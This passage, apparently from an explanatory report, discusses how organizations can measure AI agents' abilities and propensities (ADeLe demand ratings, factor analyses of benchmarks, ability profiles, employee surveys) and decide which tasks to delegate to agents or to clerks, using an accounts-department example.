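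### A general factor across AI models

The same question for AI is whether a model that outperforms others at one task tends to outperform them at every task. If so, an organization would gain little by choosing a different model for each task instead of using the best one for all of them.

The tendency is strong on public benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of AI models (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid or agentic work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks share, and the four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set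 in advance.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found almost the same thing for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75 percent of the variance. Its scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so it is only partly independent confirmation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a harder test of general knowledge. That result may be weaker evidence for specialists than it looks, because it may rest on as few as five models, the study's minimum for calculating a correlation.

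Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Kearns (2026) describes two of these studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. One found three factors, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. The other found a general factor and a narrower one, with an average correlation of 0.73. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping a factor as well as on the data.

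A large part of the general factor may reflect progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a sample that mixes old and new ones will show high correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard, and according to Zhu the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

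Range restriction also applies here, and it helps the buyer. When a company chooses among the current leading models, its options vary little in general ability, so the correlations within that shortlist should be lower than across the whole leaderboard. This leaves more room for matching models to tasks.

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than the average of its other scores does. For the four work benchmarks, the average explained 77 percent of the variation and three factors explained 81 percent. With a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data worse, the average did better. So the separate scores seem to add a little information beyond the average.

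### What matching can add when an agent can be copied

Brogden's formula needs a change before it applies to AI agents. An army can't put its best recruit in every job, but a company can run as many copies of the best model as it is willing to pay for. Matching therefore has to be compared with using the best all-round model for everything, which works much better than assigning models at random.

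Suppose a company has m models and many kinds of task, and keep the rest of Brogden's assumptions. The best model for each task is expected to score R f(m) above the average model. The best all-round model is expected to score R √r f(m) above it. Matching therefore adds only the difference:

extra gain = R f(m) (1 − √r)

| Correlation r | Gain from placing people in four jobs | Extra gain from matching four models to tasks |
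| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Both columns use R = 0.5, and the last column is in standard deviations of performance across models. The middle row is only a rough guide, because Zhu's 0.79 is a correlation between benchmark scores, while the formula needs a correlation between estimates of performance at the company's own tasks. Still, it suggests that an organization with one clearly superior model would gain little in quality from assigning tasks to several models. The results of Prunty and colleagues are consistent with this, since one of their six systems ranked first on every work activity. Matching might still save money if a cheaper model is good enough for the easy tasks.

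Even so, an organization has to decide which tasks to delegate. Correlations across models show whether the same models do best on different tasks, but they don't measure how hard each task is for all the models. Suppose every model fails at disputes 30 points more often than at invoices. The models would rank the same on both tasks, r could be 1, and matching models to tasks would add nothing, but the department should still keep the disputes with its clerks. A general factor among models is therefore compatible with jaggedness, which compares a model's abilities with the human pattern. Prunty and colleagues found that AI systems differed more from one ability to another than from one model family to another, which makes the choice between an agent and a person more important than the choice between agents.

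### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

Job analysis carries over to agents fairly well if it also covers the basic abilities employers assume people have, such as keeping track of which of two similar suppliers an email is about.

Work samples can also be used to assess agents. The department can give an agent thousands of test invoices, far more than the afternoon's worth a job candidate might tolerate, and can repeat the same ones to see whether the answers change.

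But a test that works for people may not work for an AI model. Prunty and colleagues warn that standard psychological tests are small and that the tests, or close copies, probably appear in models' training data. A person who passes a test of understanding what others believe can usually also understand this in conversation, but a model may have learned the pattern of that test and fail in a new situation. The department can reduce this risk by testing models on its own invoices, provided it hasn't published them.

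Validation is harder to transfer to AI agents. Personnel psychologists calculate a correlation across hundreds or thousands of people, but a company may be comparing only six agents. With six, a test unrelated to performance will still show a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The company can't validate a test by comparing so few agents, but it can check, across many tasks done by one agent, whether the agent succeeds on those where its test results suggest it should. This answers a slightly different question from the one in the hiring literature, and the validity of 0.33 for work samples given to people can't be used to estimate how accurate such predictions will be.

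Prunty and colleagues compare their method of scoring AI systems for work to an aptitude test that produces a shortlist of job candidates. They say it doesn't replace a pilot, just as an aptitude test doesn't replace a probationary period. That seems right, because even the best predictors correlate only loosely with how people perform at work. In the accounts department, a pilot could have the agent match invoices for a month while a clerk independently matches the same ones, and nobody would pay a supplier based on the agent's match alone.

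A clerk who passes probation will have much the same abilities a month later, but an agent may not, because its vendor can replace the underlying model. The earlier test results then describe a system the department no longer uses. Personnel psychologists could debate the same studies for decades because human abilities hardly changed. Prunty and colleagues note that the demands of work also change much more slowly than AI systems do. The department can therefore keep its job analysis and test invoices when a new version arrives, and repeat only the testing.

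## Measuring an agent's aptitude profile

The accounts department can test an agent on its own invoices, but the results cover only the tasks the department thought to test. To predict how the agent will do on other tasks, the department needs an estimate of the agent's underlying abilities. Two recent methods produce such estimates for AI models. Both rate test questions for how much of each ability they demand, then infer a model's abilities from which questions it gets right. Three researchers worked on both methods, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

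*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the older method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The journal version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title, adds further tests of the method.

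### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it, both of which can make a question harder whatever ability it calls for. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", with three example questions at every level. At level 3, it should take a sample of about 1,000 people to be 95 percent sure that at least one gets the question right, and at level 4 about 10,000.

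A separate score, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. For a multiple-choice question with four options it is 75 percent.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. Because using one language model to judge how hard questions are for others could be circular, five people also rated a sample of the questions and then settled on agreed levels. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and the five people had agreed with one another about as closely (0.83). GPT-4o therefore seems to apply the rubrics much as people do. Testing whether questions with higher ratings are also harder for AI models requires the models' results.

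The ratings suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to test with the ones they measure according to the ratings. For nine of the 14, no ability appeared on both lists. One of the nine is a civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning but also demands a good deal of several other abilities.

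### From success rates to an ability level

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve through the points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. (Strictly, it is the area under the curve, which comes to nearly the same number unless the curve is very flat.)

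For example, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions qualify for measuring knowledge of natural science. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62 percent of them right, and its curve gives an ability of 4.3. If someone padded the test with hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40 percent, but the ability would still be 4.3, because each point on the curve depends only on questions at one level. This removes much of the effect of a benchmark's mix of questions, though some dependence remains, according to the supplement to the journal version. Questions that are hard in one respect tend to be hard in others too, and the strength of that link varies between collections.

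An ability of 4.3 means that the model gets about half the questions at that level right, which is far too low a standard for paying suppliers. The level at which a model succeeds 95 percent of the time is

ability − 2.94 / slope

where the slope measures how sharply the curve falls. With a slope of 3, a model with an ability of 4.3 is 95 percent reliable up to about level 3.3. With a slope of 1, it is that reliable only up to level 1.4. An organization should therefore look at the whole curve, because two agents with the same ability score could differ greatly in how much work they can do safely.

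Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also did better at questions about what people believe and feel, though only about 300 questions tested this.

Each of these profiles needs results from only one model. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. The ADeLe Team raises this objection to studies that find only one to three factors. It also argues that so few factors would be inconsistent with jaggedness, although a general factor among models is compatible with jaggedness.

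### How well the ratings predict success

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a given AI system will succeed on a given task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed the idea in 2022. Most assessors since then have relied on text features that are hard to interpret, and they tend to do poorly on unfamiliar material.

Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of their 15 models, with only the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability score as inputs. They compared these assessors with two kinds that use the question's text. One uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other is a language model further trained to act as an assessor.

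The table gives their results as AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination. AUROC is the probability that the assessor predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question the AI model got right than for a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

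| What the assessor had to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted success no better than the language model, but training took 4 seconds, compared with 300 hours for the language model. The ratings did predict better on unfamiliar material. They were well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

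A company's own work is probably more like an unfamiliar benchmark than a familiar one, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure was only 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the test had too few very hard questions. The best models still got some level-5 questions right, so the test couldn't measure their limits.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88 percent of predictions are right. Accuracy can also be misleading here because o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly. Predicting success every time would therefore be 84 percent accurate,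 but it wouldn't identify which questions to withhold from the model.

In the supplement to the journal version, an assessor that used only unusualness, length and guessability still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks. That is a little worrying, because guessability depends partly on how people write exams, and office tasks such as totaling an invoice aren't usually multiple choice. But an assessor that used everything except those three scores lost less than 0.02 in each of the three tests, so the ability ratings alone could probably provide most of the predictive power in an office.

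Assessors of this kind can't predict some failures. Two wordings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, so the assessor can't predict that a model will answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. It also can't predict when a model will answer the same question differently on different days, as some models do.

The current version of ADeLe dates from March 2025. It covers only text, includes few interactive tasks, and has few questions at its highest level. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to 10, and the ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

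### Estimating all the abilities at once

Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe to their own set of 18 basic abilities. They estimated all the abilities together instead of drawing a separate curve for each.

The test by Prunty and colleagues has 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question. Their ratings hardly correlated on two abilities, so the researchers dropped both. One combined attention with resisting distraction, and the other was prospective memory (remembering to do something later). For the remaining 16 abilities, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The low end is weak agreement, though the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74 percent of questions. The study relies on earlier work for evidence that ratings like these match those of human experts.

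Leaving out prospective memory was reasonable given the ratings, but the omission matters for agents. An agent that promises a supplier an answer by Friday and never sends it has failed at prospective memory.

Hard questions tend to require many abilities at once, so a wrong answer often doesn't show which one was lacking. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged abilities whose demands rose and fell together, reducing the 16 to eight.

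For each ability a question needs, they calculate a margin:

m = c − D

Here c is the model's level on that ability and D is the question's demand. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra level of demand multiplies the difficulty by e, or about 2.7. A positive margin means the model has ability to spare. The model's chance of answering correctly is then

σ(α + pooled margin), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

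The intercept α shifts all the chances up or down together. The pooled margin combines the separate margins into one number, and the way it does so determines whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Prunty and colleagues use a soft minimum:

pooled margin = −(1/τ) log( (1/K) Σ e^(−τm) )

The sum runs over the K abilities the question needs. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes a plain average, so strengths compensate for weaknesses. As τ grows, the result approaches the lowest margin, so the weakest ability determines it.

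### One item under both rules

Suppose that in one test item, the model must match an invoice to an order that arrived in three deliveries. The numbers are invented, and α is 0.

| Ability | Model's level | Item's demand | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Factual knowledge | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Information integration and control | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If strengths compensate for weaknesses, the pooled margin is the average, (3 + 3 − 1) / 3 = 1.67, and the chance of success is 84 percent. If the weakest ability determines the outcome, the pooled margin is −1 and the chance is 27 percent. Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1, which gives a pooled margin of 0.06 and a chance of 52 percent. The same profile could justify delegating the task or keeping it, depending on τ, a setting most buyers would never hear about.

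The formula can also predict a higher chance of success when an item has more demands. If the item needed only information integration, the predicted chance would be 27 percent at any value of τ. Adding two easy demands raises it to 52 percent when τ is 1, because the formula averages over more abilities. A real task wouldn't behave this way, because reading the supplier's name correctly doesn't make the quantities easier to reconcile. Most questions in the test need at least five of the eight abilities, so α can absorb much of the effect there. The formula would be less trustworthy for tasks that need only one or two.

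There is some evidence from real models on how abilities combine. In the journal supplement, Zhou and colleagues subtracted each demand from the matching ability, turned the differences into probabilities and combined them, along with a term for guessability, in three ways. An ordinary average gave an AUROC of 0.741. A geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, gave 0.738, and a mean between the two gave 0.757. So partial compensation worked best, but only slightly, and none of the three came close to making the result depend only on the weakest ability. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of teaching goals, reached only 0.70 with the same formula, which suggests that ADeLe's more detailed ratings help.

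### Testing the method on made-up agents

Nobody knows an AI model's true abilities, so Prunty and colleagues first tried their method on 20 synthetic agents whose abilities they had set. They simulated each agent's answers, estimated its abilities from those answers and compared the estimates with the true values.

With τ at 0, which is pure averaging, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.79 over the eight abilities but was only 0.61 for the worst one. Nearly every question needs language, knowledge and information integration, so averaging makes it hard to tell which of them caused a failure. With τ at 1, the average rose to 0.84 and the worst case to 0.76. With τ at 2, the average rose slightly again but the worst case fell to 0.72, so τ was set to 1.

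The intercept, α, mattered more. If every ability goes up by 1 and α goes down by 1, the predictions stay the same. When Prunty and colleagues gave each agent its own intercept, they could recover the shape of its profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but not its overall level (0.12). With one intercept for all the agents, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. However, a shared intercept makes a model's estimated level depend slightly on which other models are in the comparison, which ADeLe avoids.

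Prunty and colleagues point out that they used the same formula to create the answers and to analyze them. The test therefore shows that the method works if the formula is right. They also picked τ because it made the abilities easy to recover, which is no evidence that real tasks work that way.

### Six profiles

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six real models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the profiles' levels are out of date, and their shapes may be too.

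| Ability | Average level | Accuracy on questions that need it | Strongest correlation with another estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59% | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% | 0.23 |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 56% | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% | 0.61 |
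| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% | 0.73 |

All six models had similar profiles. They were strong on knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions.

The two Gemini 3 models were ahead mainly in planning and control. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, and the next best model scored 2.37. Scores for knowledge and language varied much less between models. If newer models have continued the trend, an old profile would probably mislead a buyer most about planning.

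The weaknesses are less certain than they appear in the table. The last column shows how hard it is to separate each ability from the others, and values near 1 mean that two abilities are barely distinguishable in the data. The three lowest abilities are also the three hardest to separate. Accuracy ranged from 46 to 65 percent, varying far less than the estimated levels, and models did about as well on questions that needed planning as on those that needed language. Most questions need several abilities, so real differences between abilities can exist even when accuracies are similar, but the estimated size of those differences depends heavily on the formula.

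Prunty and colleagues define each ability's scale separately, so a 4 in language is not strictly comparable to a 4 in planning. No question in the test reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities, so the average of 5.59 for knowledge is an extrapolation.

Some of the models' apparent strength in social cognition could come from having seen the questions in training, since about a quarter of the test comes from three published benchmarks on what people believe. ADeLe tries to account for this by rating how unusual each question is. But a language model assigns that rating by judging what is likely to have appeared before, and the rating can't show what a particular model saw.

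### From a model's profile to an agent's

Both methods have so far profiled models without scaffolds, mostly on text questions with short answers. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their test includes too little on perception, long plans and tool use. These are roughly the areas where models appeared weakest and differed most.

A scaffold can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks what is happening in the background, which in effect gives the model object permanence. In the accounts department, a running list of which deliveries have arrived would serve the same purpose. A clear set of tools also means the model doesn't have to work out which actions are possible.

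A scaffold could presumably also worsen an agent's performance, for instance by feeding the model an outdated list. An organization should therefore treat a published profile as a description of one component of its agent. To profile the whole agent, it has to run the questions through the complete system, including the databases and instructions the agent will use at work.

Matching an agent to a task requires knowing what the task demands as well as the agent's aptitude profile. Prunty and colleagues combine their profiles with a survey asking employees what their work requires. The resulting scores rank models for a task but don't give a probability of success.

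### Propensities

An agent may be able to do a task and still do it badly because of how it tends to behave. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call such tendencies propensities and propose a way to measure them. In the usual models, more ability is never a disadvantage, but an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless agent picks the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, an agent tends to choose correctly if it scores between −3 and 1. They call this range the ideal band.

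They model the chance of success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower limit l and the other falling at the upper limit u:

P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the agent's propensity, a sets how steep the edges are and A scales the peak to 1. The edges are also made steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance at each limit stays close to 50 percent. In the gambling example, with this adjustment and a starting steepness of 1, an agent with a propensity of −1 always chooses correctly, an agent at 1 does so 54 percent of the time and an agent at 3 only 4 percent. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve, so the same mathematics can cover both abilities and propensities.

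Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions without knowing the answer. GPT-4.1 rated the ideal range for each question. The researchers pushed models from six families toward one extreme or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks. Propensities and abilities together predicted behavior better than either alone.

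That is a promising start, but Prunty and colleagues induced the tendencies deliberately and chose easy multiple-choice questions so that ability wouldn't affect the results. An ordinary agent's tendencies may be weaker and harder to separate from its abilities. They expect tendencies to matter more as AI systems become more capable, and suggest also measuring persistence, consistency and responses to ambiguity.

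The accounts department should probably first test whether an agent answers when it doesn't know. An agent that guesses at a smudged digit in a bank account number can send a payment to a stranger, while one that passes every smudged number to a clerk saves hardly any time.

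## Describing what a task demands and matching it to agents and people

An organization can start describing what its work demands by listing either the tasks that make up a job or the abilities those tasks require.

The standard list of tasks is O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that version 30.0 contains 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. Each task has a rating from 1 to 5 for its importance to the occupation. The psychologist Edwin Fleishman instead listed human abilities and asked people who knew a job to rate how much each ability mattered to it.

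Neither list was designed with AI in mind. Prunty and colleagues think Fleishman's list comes closest to what an AI assessment needs, but many of its abilities are physical ones that software doesn't need. O\*NET's list of skills mostly leaves out the basic abilities that an agent may lack.

### Occupational exposure scores

Economists use O\*NET to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI. In the most cited estimate, from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. Some researchers make these estimates by having people or language models judge whether AI could do each task. Others count the tasks for which people already use AI.

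Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead estimate how easily a developer could train an AI system to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from scores on its attempts. They had a language model rate every task from 1 to 10 on eight features, including whether anyone can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Tasks that need a body, about 44 percent of the total, score zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average is 75 for payroll clerks and 74 for order clerks, both among the ten highest of any occupation. The supplier-accounts department would presumably score high too.

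Even with a high score, the department wouldn't know which tasks to delegate, because the score describes what developers could train a system to do rather than what the department's own agent can do now. The score is also an average over a whole occupation, and the department has to choose between tasks within that occupation.

Exposure scores can also differ a lot depending on who or what produces them. Musicians and chief executives rank high on the measure by Eloundou and colleagues but low on ease of training, and power plant operators do the reverse. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite a study in which three language models applied the same scoring guide to the same O\*NET tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. (Their own index was much more stable. When they repeated it with two other models, the occupation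 scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals.)

Prunty and colleagues object instead that exposure scores go out of date with each new generation of AI. Counts of current use show only how people have used past systems, and experts are poor at judging what an unfamiliar system can do. But experts know their own work. A clerk can explain what makes a dispute hard, even if they have no idea whether the next model will handle disputes well.

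Some reasons to keep a task with people don't depend on ability. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a language model to judge parts of O\*NET tasks at four stages of AI progress. Besides whether a person would do the work more effectively, the criteria include whether a law or institution requires a person to do it and whether the work would lose its value if AI did it. For example, if a company's bank requires a named employee to approve large transfers, the agent's aptitude profile doesn't affect who should approve them.

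### Asking employees what their work requires

Ideally, an organization would rate its own tasks with the same scoring guides that researchers use to rate test questions. It could then compare an agent's level on each ability directly with the level the task demands. Prunty and colleagues considered this impractical on a large scale, because employees would have to rate many cases and most jobs have no collection of past tasks that a language model could rate instead. They therefore asked employees which abilities matter most.

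They collected 539 responses, 125 from people at companies they were working with and the rest from an online panel. After they removed people who didn't finish, rushed or did badly on a quiz about the abilities, 410 remained. These employees worked in six job domains:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical work, data and programming
- administration, organization and planning
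- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included checking, problem solving and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities. Prunty and colleagues then averaged the points, counting an ability as zero when someone hadn't picked it. An ability that everyone gives 4 points therefore gets the same average as one that a tenth of people give 40 points and the rest leave out.

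Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (remembering how to do learned tasks) received the most points for nearly every activity. Activities differed mainly in which abilities ranked next. Work involving other people needed more social understanding, while analytical work needed more pattern recognition.

The company employees and the online panel largely agreed on how to allocate points. The average correlation between their allocations for the same activity was about 0.8, although it was only 0.23 for writing code, which few people had chosen. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on who took part, but both groups could still be wrong about their work. Prunty and colleagues point out that people do much of their thinking automatically and can't easily report it. For instance, employees seldom picked object permanence (knowing that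 things still exist when out of sight), perhaps because adults don't notice using it. Object permanence was also the lowest of the eight abilities in the models' profiles, so the survey gives little weight to what may be their worst weakness.

### The suitability formula

To score an agent for an activity, Prunty and colleagues divide each ability's points by the total, which gives weights w that add up to 1. They then combine the agent's levels in a weighted power mean:

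S = (Σ w θᵖ)^(1/p), where θ = eᶜ

Here c is the agent's level on an ability, on the same logarithmic scale as its profile. The exponent p determines how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average of the θ values. At the default, p = 0, it becomes a geometric mean, so log S is the weighted average of the levels themselves. As p falls further, the score moves toward the agent's lowest level.

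Suppose the clerks split their points for disputes equally between language and planning. Agent A has a level of 5 in language and 1 in planning, and agent B has 3 in both. (Both agents are invented.)

| Exponent p | Agent A's score (log S) | Agent B's score (log S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Far below zero | close to 1.0 | 3.0 |

At p = 1, A's levels become θ values of 148.4 and 2.7. Their average is 75.6, and the logarithm of that is 4.3, so A's skill with language almost makes up for its poor planning. At p = −1, B is clearly better. The department would choose A, B or either one depending on the exponent, and measuring the agents would not show which exponent is right.

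The exponent p is closely related to τ, the setting that determined how abilities combine when Prunty and colleagues estimated the profiles. With equal weights, τ corresponds to p = −τ. They set τ to 1, which corresponds to p = −1, but their default for p is 0, which penalizes weaknesses less. They treat p as an organization's own choice about how to compare agents, separate from how abilities produce success. Still, it's hard to see why a weakness should matter less at work than it did in the test, so an organization that trusts the profiles has some reason to try −1 as well.

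The choice of exponent hardly affected which of the six profiled models ranked first. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on all 18 activities at the default setting. It stayed first on 17 of them at every exponent tried from −2 to 2, and lost the lead in administrative work only at an exponent of 2. Its main advantages were in planning and in combining information, which employees consider important for almost everything they do. The order of the other models is less certain, because only about six of the 15 possible pairs among the six models had clearly different scores on a typical activity.

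The scores don't separate activities very well either. Across the six models, administrative work scored highest at 3.47, building rapport scored 3.18 and checking scored 2.94, each with an uncertainty of more than 0.2 in either direction.

### One company's results

Prunty and colleagues also applied the method to a single business, which they call Company X, using responses from 35 employees, most of them in administration or customer service. The researchers plotted each activity's importance to the employees against the models' average suitability for it. Communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for AI. Problem solving and computer use were also important, but many of the models scored poorly on them.

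The dividing lines on the plot were the medians, so about half the activities would count as suitable however good the models were. A company could set its own threshold, but the scores have no obvious cutoff. The case illustrates how to use the method but doesn't show that it works, because Prunty and colleagues didn't compare the recommendations with any model's later performance at Company X.

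They also calculate a priority score by multiplying an activity's importance by the agent's suitability for it. Research, administrative work and data analysis score highest across the full sample. An organization should be careful with this score. An activity may be important because mistakes in it have serious consequences, and the formula would then give it a higher priority for automation.

### Importance is not demand

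Prunty and colleagues say the survey's main limitation is that it measures how important an ability is to a task, not how much of the ability the task demands. Suppose the clerks give language 60 points and social understanding 40, both for routine replies and for disputes. An agent then gets the same suitability score for both tasks, even if it nearly always succeeds at one and often fails at the other. Because the points always add up to 100, a harder task doesn't get more of them. The scores can therefore be used to rank agents, but not to estimate the chance that one will succeed.

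Rating the demands of actual cases would fix this. Doing so is impractical for a whole company but may be manageable for one department. The accounts department has only four tasks to decide on and has years of invoices and dispute emails on file. It could have a language model rate a few hundred of them and ask two experienced clerks to check a sample.

Even then, the ratings would describe what the work demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory but AI models often succeed by matching patterns. An agent might therefore do well at a task it looks unsuited for. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing the predictions with agents' results at work.

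### Fitts's list

People were deciding how to divide work between humans and machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, which included a list of what each seemed to do better. De Winter and Dodou reprint it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). In shortened form, it reads:

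| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
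| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do in the future, which is a reason not to read their list literally, as a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Parts of the list are now out of date. It puts storing and recalling large amounts of information in the human column, yet factual knowledge is the strongest ability in the profiles that Prunty and colleagues estimated for AI models.

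Updating the entries wouldn't satisfy the list's critics. Some pointed out that it ignores tasks that both people and machines do well, or that neither does well. Hancock and Scallen argued in 1996 that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in such terms. In 1963, Jordan accepted that the list's facts were correct but rejected comparing people with machines, and wanted designers to ask how the two could complement each other.

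De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of how people usually divide work, which they say was never meant as instructions for engineers. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, that automating a task makes sense if and only if the machine outperforms the person. That rule may describe past decisions well, but it fails as advice when people are better at every task and don't have time to do them all.

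### Using scarce human hours

Suppose an accounts clerk succeeds on 99 percent of routine replies and the agent on 98 percent, while on disputes the clerk succeeds 95 percent of the time and the agent 70 percent. The clerk is better at both, so anyone following Fitts's list literally would assign both to the clerk.

| Task | Clerk's success rate | Agent's success rate | Failures the clerk would prevent per 100 tasks |
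| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine replies | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Disputes | 95% | 70% | 25 |

Suppose there are 100 of each, and the clerk has time for only 100 tasks. If the clerk takes the replies and the agent takes the disputes, about 31 tasks will fail. If they swap, about 7 will fail, only one more than if the clerk had done all 200, so the clerk's limited time should go to disputes.

This applies the idea of comparative advantage, which economists mostly use to explain trade. Even if one country is better than another at making everything, both can gain if each concentrates on what it does best relative to the other. The clerk has an absolute advantage in both tasks but a comparative advantage only in handling disputes.

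Disputes usually take longer than replies, which makes the advantage smaller. If failures of both kinds were equally costly, the clerk's time would be better spent on replies once a dispute took more than 25 times as long. But a bad settlement usually costs more than a bad email. Taking both into account, the value of an hour of the clerk's time on a task is

(clerk's success rate − agent's success rate) × cost of a failure / hours per task

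If a dispute takes two hours and a bad settlement loses $500, each hour the clerk spends on disputes saves 0.25 × 500 / 2 = $62.50. If a reply takes four minutes and a bad one loses $5, each hour spent on replies saves 75 cents. The department should first give the clerk the work that saves the most per hour, then continue down the list until the clerk's hours run out.

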